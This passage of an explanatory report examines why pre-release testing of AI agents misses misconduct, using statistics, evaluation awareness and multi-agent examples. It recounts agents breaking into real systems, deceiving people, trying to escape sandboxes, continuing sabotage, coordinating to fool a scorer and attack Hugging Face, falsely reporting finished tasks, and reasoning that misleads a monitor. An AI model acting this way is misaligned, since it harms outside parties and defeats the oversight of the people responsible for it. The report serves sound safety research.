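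The system card for Claude Opus 4 had described something similar a year earlier, when a model in a simulation blackmailed a person who stood in its way. A reader of that card could have identified the harm, but estimating it would have been much harder because OpenClaw's users choose the model and its permissions. Outsiders would also find it difficult to know how far an owner's instructions encouraged an agent.

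### Did testing fail, or do its job?

UK AISI calls the July incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and it was partly right. The institute says that deception by an agent in pursuit of its task had been "largely theoretical" before July. Testers then learned that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could overstep their limits, and that Mythos 5 would sometimes try to deceive strangers to finish a job. Anthropic has since added imitations of the incidents to its pre-release tests, and its newer models misbehave less often in them.

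But these tests were meant to measure hacking skill, and the misconduct was a by-product that affected real people. It revealed something about the agents, but it also showed that nobody had properly assessed the risks of the tests themselves. Both organisations now accept this. UK AISI will require its staff to justify internet access each time, and Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can rely on its monitoring.

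The timing of detection matters too. UK AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour, which fits the favourable reading fairly well. Anthropic's incidents don't fit it, because the company didn't find the January 2026 run with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, when Opus 4.6 was already an older model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either. The evidence existed before the finished model was released, but it could not influence the release because nobody had read it.

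Even in the UK case, testing succeeded only as a search for behaviours. The earlier tests failed as forecasts in both places, since developers and testers had examined similar models many times without expecting such serious conduct. An organisation about to release an agent needs a search to discover behaviours and a forecast to estimate whether each will occur once a year or a thousand times.

### Why these cases give no success rate

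Tests before general release caught two of the seven cases in the table. That proportion is not a measure of how often testing works, because the table includes only cases that somebody noticed and then chose, or had, to publish. Claude models appear in five of the seven, partly because Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and reported what it found, so a company that searched less would appear to have fewer problems.

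Companies also differ in how readily they disclose. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test in May 2026. Google made this public only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Most published accounts come from the organisation that ran the test or built the model. For this reason, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce called for independent verification in response to Anthropic's October report.

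The public record could give a very inaccurate picture of how many harmful habits tests catch. Suppose that a company's agents have 100 such habits. Its testers find 80, and the company corrects 70 of these without disclosing them and describes the other ten in a system card. Of the 20 that the testers miss, ten become public. The published cases would then be ten caught and ten missed, a rate of 50 per cent, when the true rate is 80 per cent. If the agents had another 100 harmful habits that neither the testers nor the public noticed, the published count would be the same, but the true rate would be 40 per cent.

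## Why does a tested agent still surprise?

The imaginary company's testers may have missed the 20 harmful habits for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They trace the gap to three weaknesses. First, many tests fail to measure the ability they are named after, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Second, good scores may not carry over to real use. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Third, testers cannot think of every way a model might fail.

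Running the same tests for longer would have exposed some of the 20 habits, but the others would have stayed hidden no matter how long the company kept testing.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction p of its tasks, and each test is an independent draw from the same mix of tasks. The chance that the behaviour appears in none of n tests is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

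If a behaviour occurs once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it. If customers then give the agent 100 million tasks, it will probably occur about 100 times.

A developer can use the same formula to estimate how high the true rate could be after a clean record. The chance of a clean record is 5 per cent when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nothing happens in n independent tests, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can say with that confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for up to 30,000 cases in 100 million tasks.

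To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer needs three million clean tests. This may be feasible for short questions to a chatbot, but the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three million runs of 20 hours would take 10,000 agents 250 days.

A small sample of long runs provides very little evidence of how an agent will behave. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, five of the seven models did nothing wrong in 44 runs between them, about nine each. A model as prone to misconduct as Mythos 5, which overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs, would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing nine independent runs without misconduct.

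These calculations assume that tests are independent, which they rarely are. Testers usually run a limited number of scenarios many times. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the agent misbehaves, the repeats add little. The developer then has the equivalent of about 100 tests, and the limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. In a similar case, Claude Opus 4.7's four runs in the break-ins were all attempts at the same exercise, and all attacked the same company. Runs can also affect one another, as when agents in the UK test used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

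Failures in use also come in clusters. Every customer of a purchasing agent may have the same version, so a new discount scheme that leads one copy to split orders will lead the others to do the same. The average might still be one failure per million tasks, but the developer could see none for months and then 100 in an afternoon.

### Untested combinations

An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, permissions, instructions and surroundings, and the combinations multiply quickly. If an office agent has 20 tools, and a customer can switch each one off, make it read-only or allow it in full, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Testing one per second would take 110 years. The wording of requests also varies, and small differences can matter. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety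 training.

Software engineers partly solve this problem by testing every pair of settings, because many faults appear when just two settings coincide. The office agent has 1,710 such pairings, and a single test covers 190 of them, so a few dozen tests would be enough to cover them all.

Testing settings in pairs would probably not have exposed the conduct in the break-ins. The exercise that Anthropic had never tried contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. To do real damage, the agent also needed a live internet connection and no filters, so four conditions had to occur together. Testers can also vary only the settings they think to list. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target, and few testers would have listed that as a setting to vary.

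The behaviour was easy to find once Anthropic built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting harmful software, in 82 per cent of runs. An AI auditor adapted the scenario to draw out misconduct, so the figure is probably higher than a fixed exercise would give. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use.

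The overall rate of a behaviour is the chance that the setting arises multiplied by the chance that the agent misbehaves in it. If one task in a million met these conditions, Mythos 5 would misbehave this way about 0.82 times per million tasks. A tester might need millions of randomly drawn tasks to see it once, but would need only two or three runs if they knew which setting to build.

Test results from one setting can be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour in another. Anthropic tested its models in three simulated scenarios based on recent incidents: the hacking exercise, coding tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the isolated environment where it ran), and a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

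| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises but never tried to leave its sandbox, while Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to try to escape than to do severe harm. A developer who ran only the third scenario would have seen nothing wrong with any of the models. That scenario could detect the behaviour, because a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic warns against reading much into the models' exact order, because the results depend on how it set up the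 auditor.

The point at which a test begins can also affect its results. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when they gave models research tasks. UK AISI has also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so in 7 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The institute advises caution about these results, partly because its tests cover only some kinds of misconduct.

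*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda for studying AI with the methods of social science, states that researchers can infer from a model's choices what goal it acts as if it had, but only for the contexts and prompts they used. They need further tests to find out whether the inference holds for others.

More testing reduces this problem if the tests are new. A developer who can do 10,000 runs will usually find more kinds of misconduct by running 5,000 scenarios twice each than by running 100 scenarios 100 times each. Anthropic's new tests, which imitate its incidents, should catch those behaviours if they return, but the company expects that other gaps remain.

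### Tests that models recognise

AI tests can give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a police car, so a speed survey taken from one will be wrong however many drivers it records. A model's belief that it is being tested, whether or not it is correct, is called evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether anyone would come to harm if the answer in it were subtly wrong. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between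 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not whether it would consider the matter unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a method for reading a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model recognised a test without being prompted to. These signs appeared in about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

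Anthropic also estimates how often a model's recognition that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post on the company's latest system card, reports that an AI judge linked internal signs of this recognition to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no information about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

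There is evidence of both effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added one line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

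In Anthropic's hacking exercise, awareness of the simulation had the opposite effect. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly said that their surroundings were simulated. If they would have held back on a real network, the test overstated the danger.

Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, so a developer can't correct the measured rate of misconduct by adding a fixed margin. More runs don't remove the error either, and they make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate. If the true cheating rate is 34 per cent but the test's wording lowers it to 7 per cent, 100 runs will give an estimate of about 7 per cent, give or take five points, and 10,000 runs will give about 7 per cent, give or take half a point.

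Some researchers find that awareness matters less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues that treats recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it as separate abilities that vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, similarly argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Whether a model says it is being tested may therefore be a poor guide to whether its behaviour has changed.

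Some evaluators already cannot reach a conclusion because the model seems to know it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's conduct because the model appeared to recognise the test. When UK AISI staff investigated the July incident, they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of their results because it too often recognised that their scenarios were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

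More realistic tests can help. In April 2026, Souly and colleagues reported that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish the study's simulated coding sessions from real ones. But evaluators have to check this again for each new model, because models are getting better at telling the difference.

### Real systems that models take for tests

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that takes the real world for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues examined whether this belief explained the attack.

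The investigators went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done, and the investigators edited this summary. Each edit added a sign that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

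After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it went on to attack in every run, even after 16 edits. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A false belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment also shows that asking a model about an action can be a poor way to predict whether the model will take it. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. However, the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three Claude models.

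The models tended to reason towards conclusions that allowed them to continue. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the situation was a simulation. Anthropic found a similar bias in its own break-in. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from that run, without the history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

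Anthropic had little chance of noticing the excuse "this isn't real" during training. An automated classifier flagged biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, and this excuse accounted for 0.5 per cent of those, or roughly one training episode in 10,000. But it was the usual excuse in the later hacking exercise. In 76 per cent of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it treated the network as real but the people as bots or actors.

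The excuse can also mislead whoever reviews the records. Anthropic ran the record of Mythos 5's break-in through an AI monitor meant to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A developer may therefore miss the behaviour even if a test produces it.

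All these follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that doubted they were real was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model recognises the simulation. They reason that because some models also call real settings simulated, an agent that does harm whenever it believes a setting is simulated will sometimes do real harm.

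### Changes after the assessment

Assessors test one version of a model with particular tools and a time limit, but customers may later use it with better tools and no time limit.

More computing time can turn an unlikely success into a likely one. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of finding a way into a network on each attempt, and can tell when it has succeeded. Testers who allow one attempt will probably record a failure. A customer who pays for 50 independent attempts with the same model has a 92 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95^50). Bengio and colleagues point out that this weakens rules that require scrutiny of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, since a model can gain ability in use without crossing that threshold.

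Memory has a similar effect. A purchasing agent that discovers in March that it can avoid the approval limit by splitting orders may save a note about it. In April it then starts out knowing the trick, whereas every copy in the developer's tests started with no saved notes.

Assessors can also underestimate an ability because they have not found the best way to draw it out. Earlier researchers had used the same five questions to test every model's ability to recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues chose questions to suit each model. Without any change to the models, scores rose by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 separates guessing from perfection.

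Developers and customers also change the models. For example, UK AISI tested a stronger version of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch. Customers' changes can have less obvious effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a company would not have detected the change by repeating its old benchmarks.

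Conduct can also improve during training. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, and the average fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of training to 1.7 near the end. Tests of the early version would have overstated biased reasoning in the finished model.

Even extensive testing before release cannot measure the effect of a tool that a customer connects later. Testers can try likely additions in advance and allow for some growth in ability, but someone still has to retest the agent after each significant change.

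### Judgements that nobody reopened

Decisions based on old test results may stay in place even after new results arrive. UK AISI kept giving its test agents open internet access because of a judgement about earlier, weaker models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

More testing would not have corrected this, because the institute already had the relevant results. Its job was to measure how fast models' hacking skills were growing, and it had called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models. Nobody connected that finding to the internet access its own test agents had. That access was a standard part of the set-up and had caused no known trouble, so the people who ran the tests had no reason to think about it each time.

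In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misconduct as "low", up from "very low". It made the change only after recent incidents, citing greater uncertainty. Neither rating has a number attached, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

An assessor can make an outdated judgement easier to notice by writing down the assumptions it depends on. For example, UK AISI could have recorded that internet access was acceptable only for models that could not complete a certain simulated attack. It would then have had to reconsider that access when a model first completed the attack.

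## Can many agents be assessed one at a time?

In most tests before release, assessors also assume that the agent will work alone, though they seldom write this down. Few companies deliberately build groups of agents yet, according to Reid and colleagues. But coding tools already start extra agents to work on parts of a job in parallel, and office agents that serve different employees can interact through shared documents and calendars. If a group's behaviour were just the sum of its members' behaviour, an assessor could test each agent separately and add up the results.

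### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent divides the work among three agents. A sales agent forecasts how many boxes customers will need, a stock agent turns the forecast into a target for the warehouse, and the purchasing agent places the order. Each adds 20 per cent in case of surprises. The company tests each agent alone and passes it if its figure is never lower than the figure it received and never more than 25 per cent higher. The warehouse has room for 1,500 boxes.

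| Agent | Figure it receives | Figure it passes on | Its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,200 | Pass |
| Stock | 1,200 | 1,440 | Pass |
| Purchasing | 1,440 | 1,728 | Pass |

The company ends up with 1,728 boxes for an expected demand of 1,000, and 228 of them don't fit in the warehouse. The purchasing agent's test could not reveal this, because 1,728 is a reasonable order for an agent that receives a target of 1,440. To find the problem, someone had to compare the final order with the expected demand.

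Agents can also exhaust a shared resource even when each one uses it correctly. Suppose four purchasing agents share an account holding £100,000, and each checks the balance before placing an order for £30,000. If all four check at the same moment, each finds enough money and places its order, and together they overspend by £20,000. A test of one agent will never produce this failure, because no other agent is spending from the account.

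Dividing work among agents can leave none of them responsible for a safety goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes how agents that keep to their own roles neglect goals that concern the whole system. It compares this to the bystander effect in humans, citing the psychologists Darley and Latané's 1968 work on how people are less likely to help when others are present. Attackers can also exploit the division of labour. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) mentions research in which attackers got harmful work out of models that were each safe on their own by splitting the work into parts.

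Errors can grow as they pass from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event there when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found it treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Having agents check one another helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

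Imitation can make a group's behaviour depend on a tiny difference in one member. In a 1978 model of riots by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins in once a certain number of others have. The first person needs nobody else, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the riot stops at one rioter. An assessor who tested each person alone would find one rioter in 100 in both crowds.

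*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, by constructing examples, that two agents can each be safe on every input when acting alone but unsafe together. Passing every individual test therefore doesn't guarantee that a group is safe, though the examples are specially built and don't show that most groups are unsafe. An assessor can instead treat the group as one larger agent, but in the paper's model, they may then have to watch n agents for N^n steps before declaring the group safe, where N depends on the limits of a single agent. If N were 1,000, the assessor might have to watch two agents for a million steps and ten agents for 10^30.

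### The Hugging Face incident

Most of these mechanisms appeared together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

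From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness, but the designers unintentionally made an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, but all of them fetched software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the store, and found that they could leave messages there.

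The first message on what became the main board, posted late on 8 July, was a request for ideas about an impossible task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the board, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They shared out work, agreed rules about who could change shared files, and eventually began signing messages to prove who had sent them. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

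The agents soon worked out the correct answers to their exercises without solving them, and they could have got full marks by submitting those answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they set out to deceive it, though OpenAI had not set up this check. The belief, which the agents had based on a research paper about the exercises, spread on the board and kept hundreds of agents busy for days.

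The attack grew out of this project, because agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day, an agent got access to data on one of the company's servers, and others dropped their own work to join. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the board's active agents to over 90 per cent, and about 700 agents took part in all.

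Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person. But such reasoning rarely changed what the agents did. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

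Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it had run for a very long time. For example, an agent working alone stops when it submits its answer, so it can never learn how the scoring works. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own results, and arranged for the others to get the findings. Some agreed to do this only after other agents pressed them.

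### What a test of one agent could have shown

OpenAI's assumption that its agents were isolated from one another had already failed once. By 26 June, agents were leaving one another messages in the same store, and one had gained administrator access to it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given the agents this access, and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

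A test of one agent could have revealed part of the danger. A single agent given an impossible exercise would probably have looked for ways to cheat and strayed outside its limits, as Claude models did in Anthropic's tests. A containment test could also have checked whether two agents could reach each other through the store. Neither test requires a theory of how groups behave.

But a lone agent has no other agent to recruit it or ask it to sacrifice its result, so no test of one agent could have measured how readily agents would join in. A small test might also have missed the board. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were at most 6 per cent of them, and a tester who examined ten agents at random would have had a better than even chance of finding none that had used it.

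OpenAI had considerable control over the investigation. It chose the period, which excluded earlier episodes in training and a later break-in to its own systems, and it could redact any non-public information. It withheld some details about how it trained and used the main model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

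The amount of data also made the assessment difficult. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The other 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not access. Their counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of why agents cooperated is less certain. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of what happened, but this training was outside the investigation's scope.

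### A reconstruction with a single agent

In Anthropic's simplified version of the attack, none of its production models attacked Hugging Face, but a model trained in ways that encourage cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. The agent gets a hacking exercise that it cannot complete honestly, and is told that other routes to the answer do not count. It can find a message board where other agents appear to have left notes about attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic made the break-in easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill.

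The 38 per cent result supports Anthropic's view that rewarding a model for exploiting flawed scoring can make attacks like this more likely. The production models could read other agents' notes and still did not attack, which is mildly reassuring about imitation. But in the UK institute's July test, agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

But notes on a board are a weak substitute for a group of agents, which can answer questions, hand out work and pressure an agent that hesitates. Anthropic also tested only its own models, so the result provides little evidence about the OpenAI models that carried out the real attack.

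The zeros are also consistent with a low rate of attacks. Anthropic's margin of error for the 38 per cent is about 26 to 52 per cent, which suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to 6 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would attack is 1 − 0.99^1200, or more than 99.99 per cent. That agent could then tell the others how it had succeeded.

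### Experiments with interacting agents

Researchers have started to test groups of agents directly. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. Some tasks came from an imaginary consultancy and others from a software team. The groups did the work better but followed the guidelines less well. Although the researchers chose tasks that would bring out this conflict, the results show that an individual agent's score can be too favourable as a forecast for a group.

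*Aligning AI Teams* found that having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably bring a team's behaviour back to that of the same model working alone. It tested both remedies in settings where teams were already known to behave differently from the single agent.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) used a more realistic setting. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers, some of whom tried to cause trouble, interacted with agents in a live laboratory. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and a shared chat service, and could run commands on computers. The study describes 11 cases, in which agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged systems, and picked up unsafe practices from one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Another agent that relied on such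 a report would start its own work from a false premise. The study was exploratory and does not report how often these behaviours occur.

Assessors can also list possible failures before they run any experiment. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues published a taxonomy of 17 systemic risks in seven categories. It includes herding, misuse of shared resources, and the "lack of system-level safety" that comes from unsafe combinations of safe components. In one of their scenarios, a welfare agency's agent wrongly labels a citizen "high-risk" and the label spreads to other departments, whose agents treat it as fact. Another entry, "uncontrollable communication", is close to a description of what happened at OpenAI seven months later. But the taxonomy contains no estimates of likelihood. OpenAI could have learned from it what to look for, but would not have learned that the danger lay in its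 software store.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however well people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see, so small failures can combine unexpectedly. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

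Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make a system less safe, since each adds parts that may interact unexpectedly. On this view, an assessor who checks components one by one will miss the accidents that matter most, and adding an AI monitor to a group of agents does not necessarily make it safer.

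The main objection to Perrow's theory is that some complex, tightly coupled organisations have very good safety records. In the 1980s, the Berkeley researchers Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They attributed the crews' reliability to constant training, overlapping checks and letting even junior sailors stop a landing. The theory is hard to test against such cases because Perrow gave no way of measuring complexity or coupling. His defenders can therefore decide after the fact that any safe system is less complex or less tightly coupled than it looks.

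The Hugging Face incident fits only half of the theory. The interactions were certainly unexpected, since agents used a software store as a meeting place and a faulty set of exercises gave them a reason to do so. But the coupling was loose, because more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first access to Hugging Face's servers, and there had been an earlier board in June. People could have intervened, so the incident does not show that accidents with groups of agents are inevitable.

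It is unclear whether AI companies could match the reliability of an aircraft carrier. Carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while a company may replace the model behind its agents several times a year.

### Cumulative effects in environmental assessment

Environmental assessors have a similar problem with projects that are harmless alone. If ten factories each take 5 per cent of a river's summer flow, ten separate assessments may each find the loss acceptable, although together they take half the flow. Assessors call such combined impacts cumulative effects. Effects can add up, as they do here. They can also be synergistic, when the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate ones, or antagonistic, when it is smaller.

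Singh and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the 68 statements they reviewed explicitly considered synergistic or antagonistic effects. Another 15 per cent considered only additive effects, 53 per cent described a method that did not mention interactions, and 28 per cent gave results without explaining any method. Assessors usually looked for overlap between the areas disturbed by different projects, rather than for the processes through which one impact changes another. No statement proposed extra mitigation for cumulative effects.

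Singh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an assessment usually covers one project, and a developer can take protective measures only on land it controls. A factory owner cannot order the other nine to use less water. The same obstacle applies to AI agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company that governs all the agents can test them together, as the company with the three ordering agents should have done. Once its purchasing agent deals with suppliers' agents, it can test only its own agents.

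The operator of an online marketplace is better placed than any firm trading on it to assess how agents behave together. It can observe every agent's orders and require each firm to submit its agent to joint tests before trading, whereas nobody has the power to do this on the open internet.

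## Can better tests forecast what an agent will do?

Testers can watch agents, alone or together, for thousands of runs, but customers may start millions. Because of this difference, several research teams have tried since 2025 to forecast how often a model will misbehave once many people use it. Some have made numerical forecasts and compared them with what happened, which hardly anyone had done before the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

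### From a thousand queries to a million

If a model refuses a dangerous request once, the developer learns little about the chance that it will refuse the same request ten thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure how close each query comes to producing the behaviour, even when no harmful answer appears. Their method has five steps:

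1. Find each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the share of answers that would show the behaviour if the model answered the query over and over. For a fixed piece of harmful text, testers can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
2. Keep the ten queries with the highest p.
3. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
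4. Fit a straight line to these scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods, suggests that for the highest scores ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ and a is negative.
5. Extend the line. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the top 1/n of all queries, so setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting the score back into a probability gives a simple rule for Q(n), the p to expect from the worst of n queries:

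−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a.

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks −ln Q by the same proportion. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top 1 per cent have a p of at least one in a million, and the worst query has a p of one in 10,000, so −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. A real forecast would use ten points instead of these two. The rest of the table is calculated by reducing −ln Q by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries.

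| Number of queries | −ln Q | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
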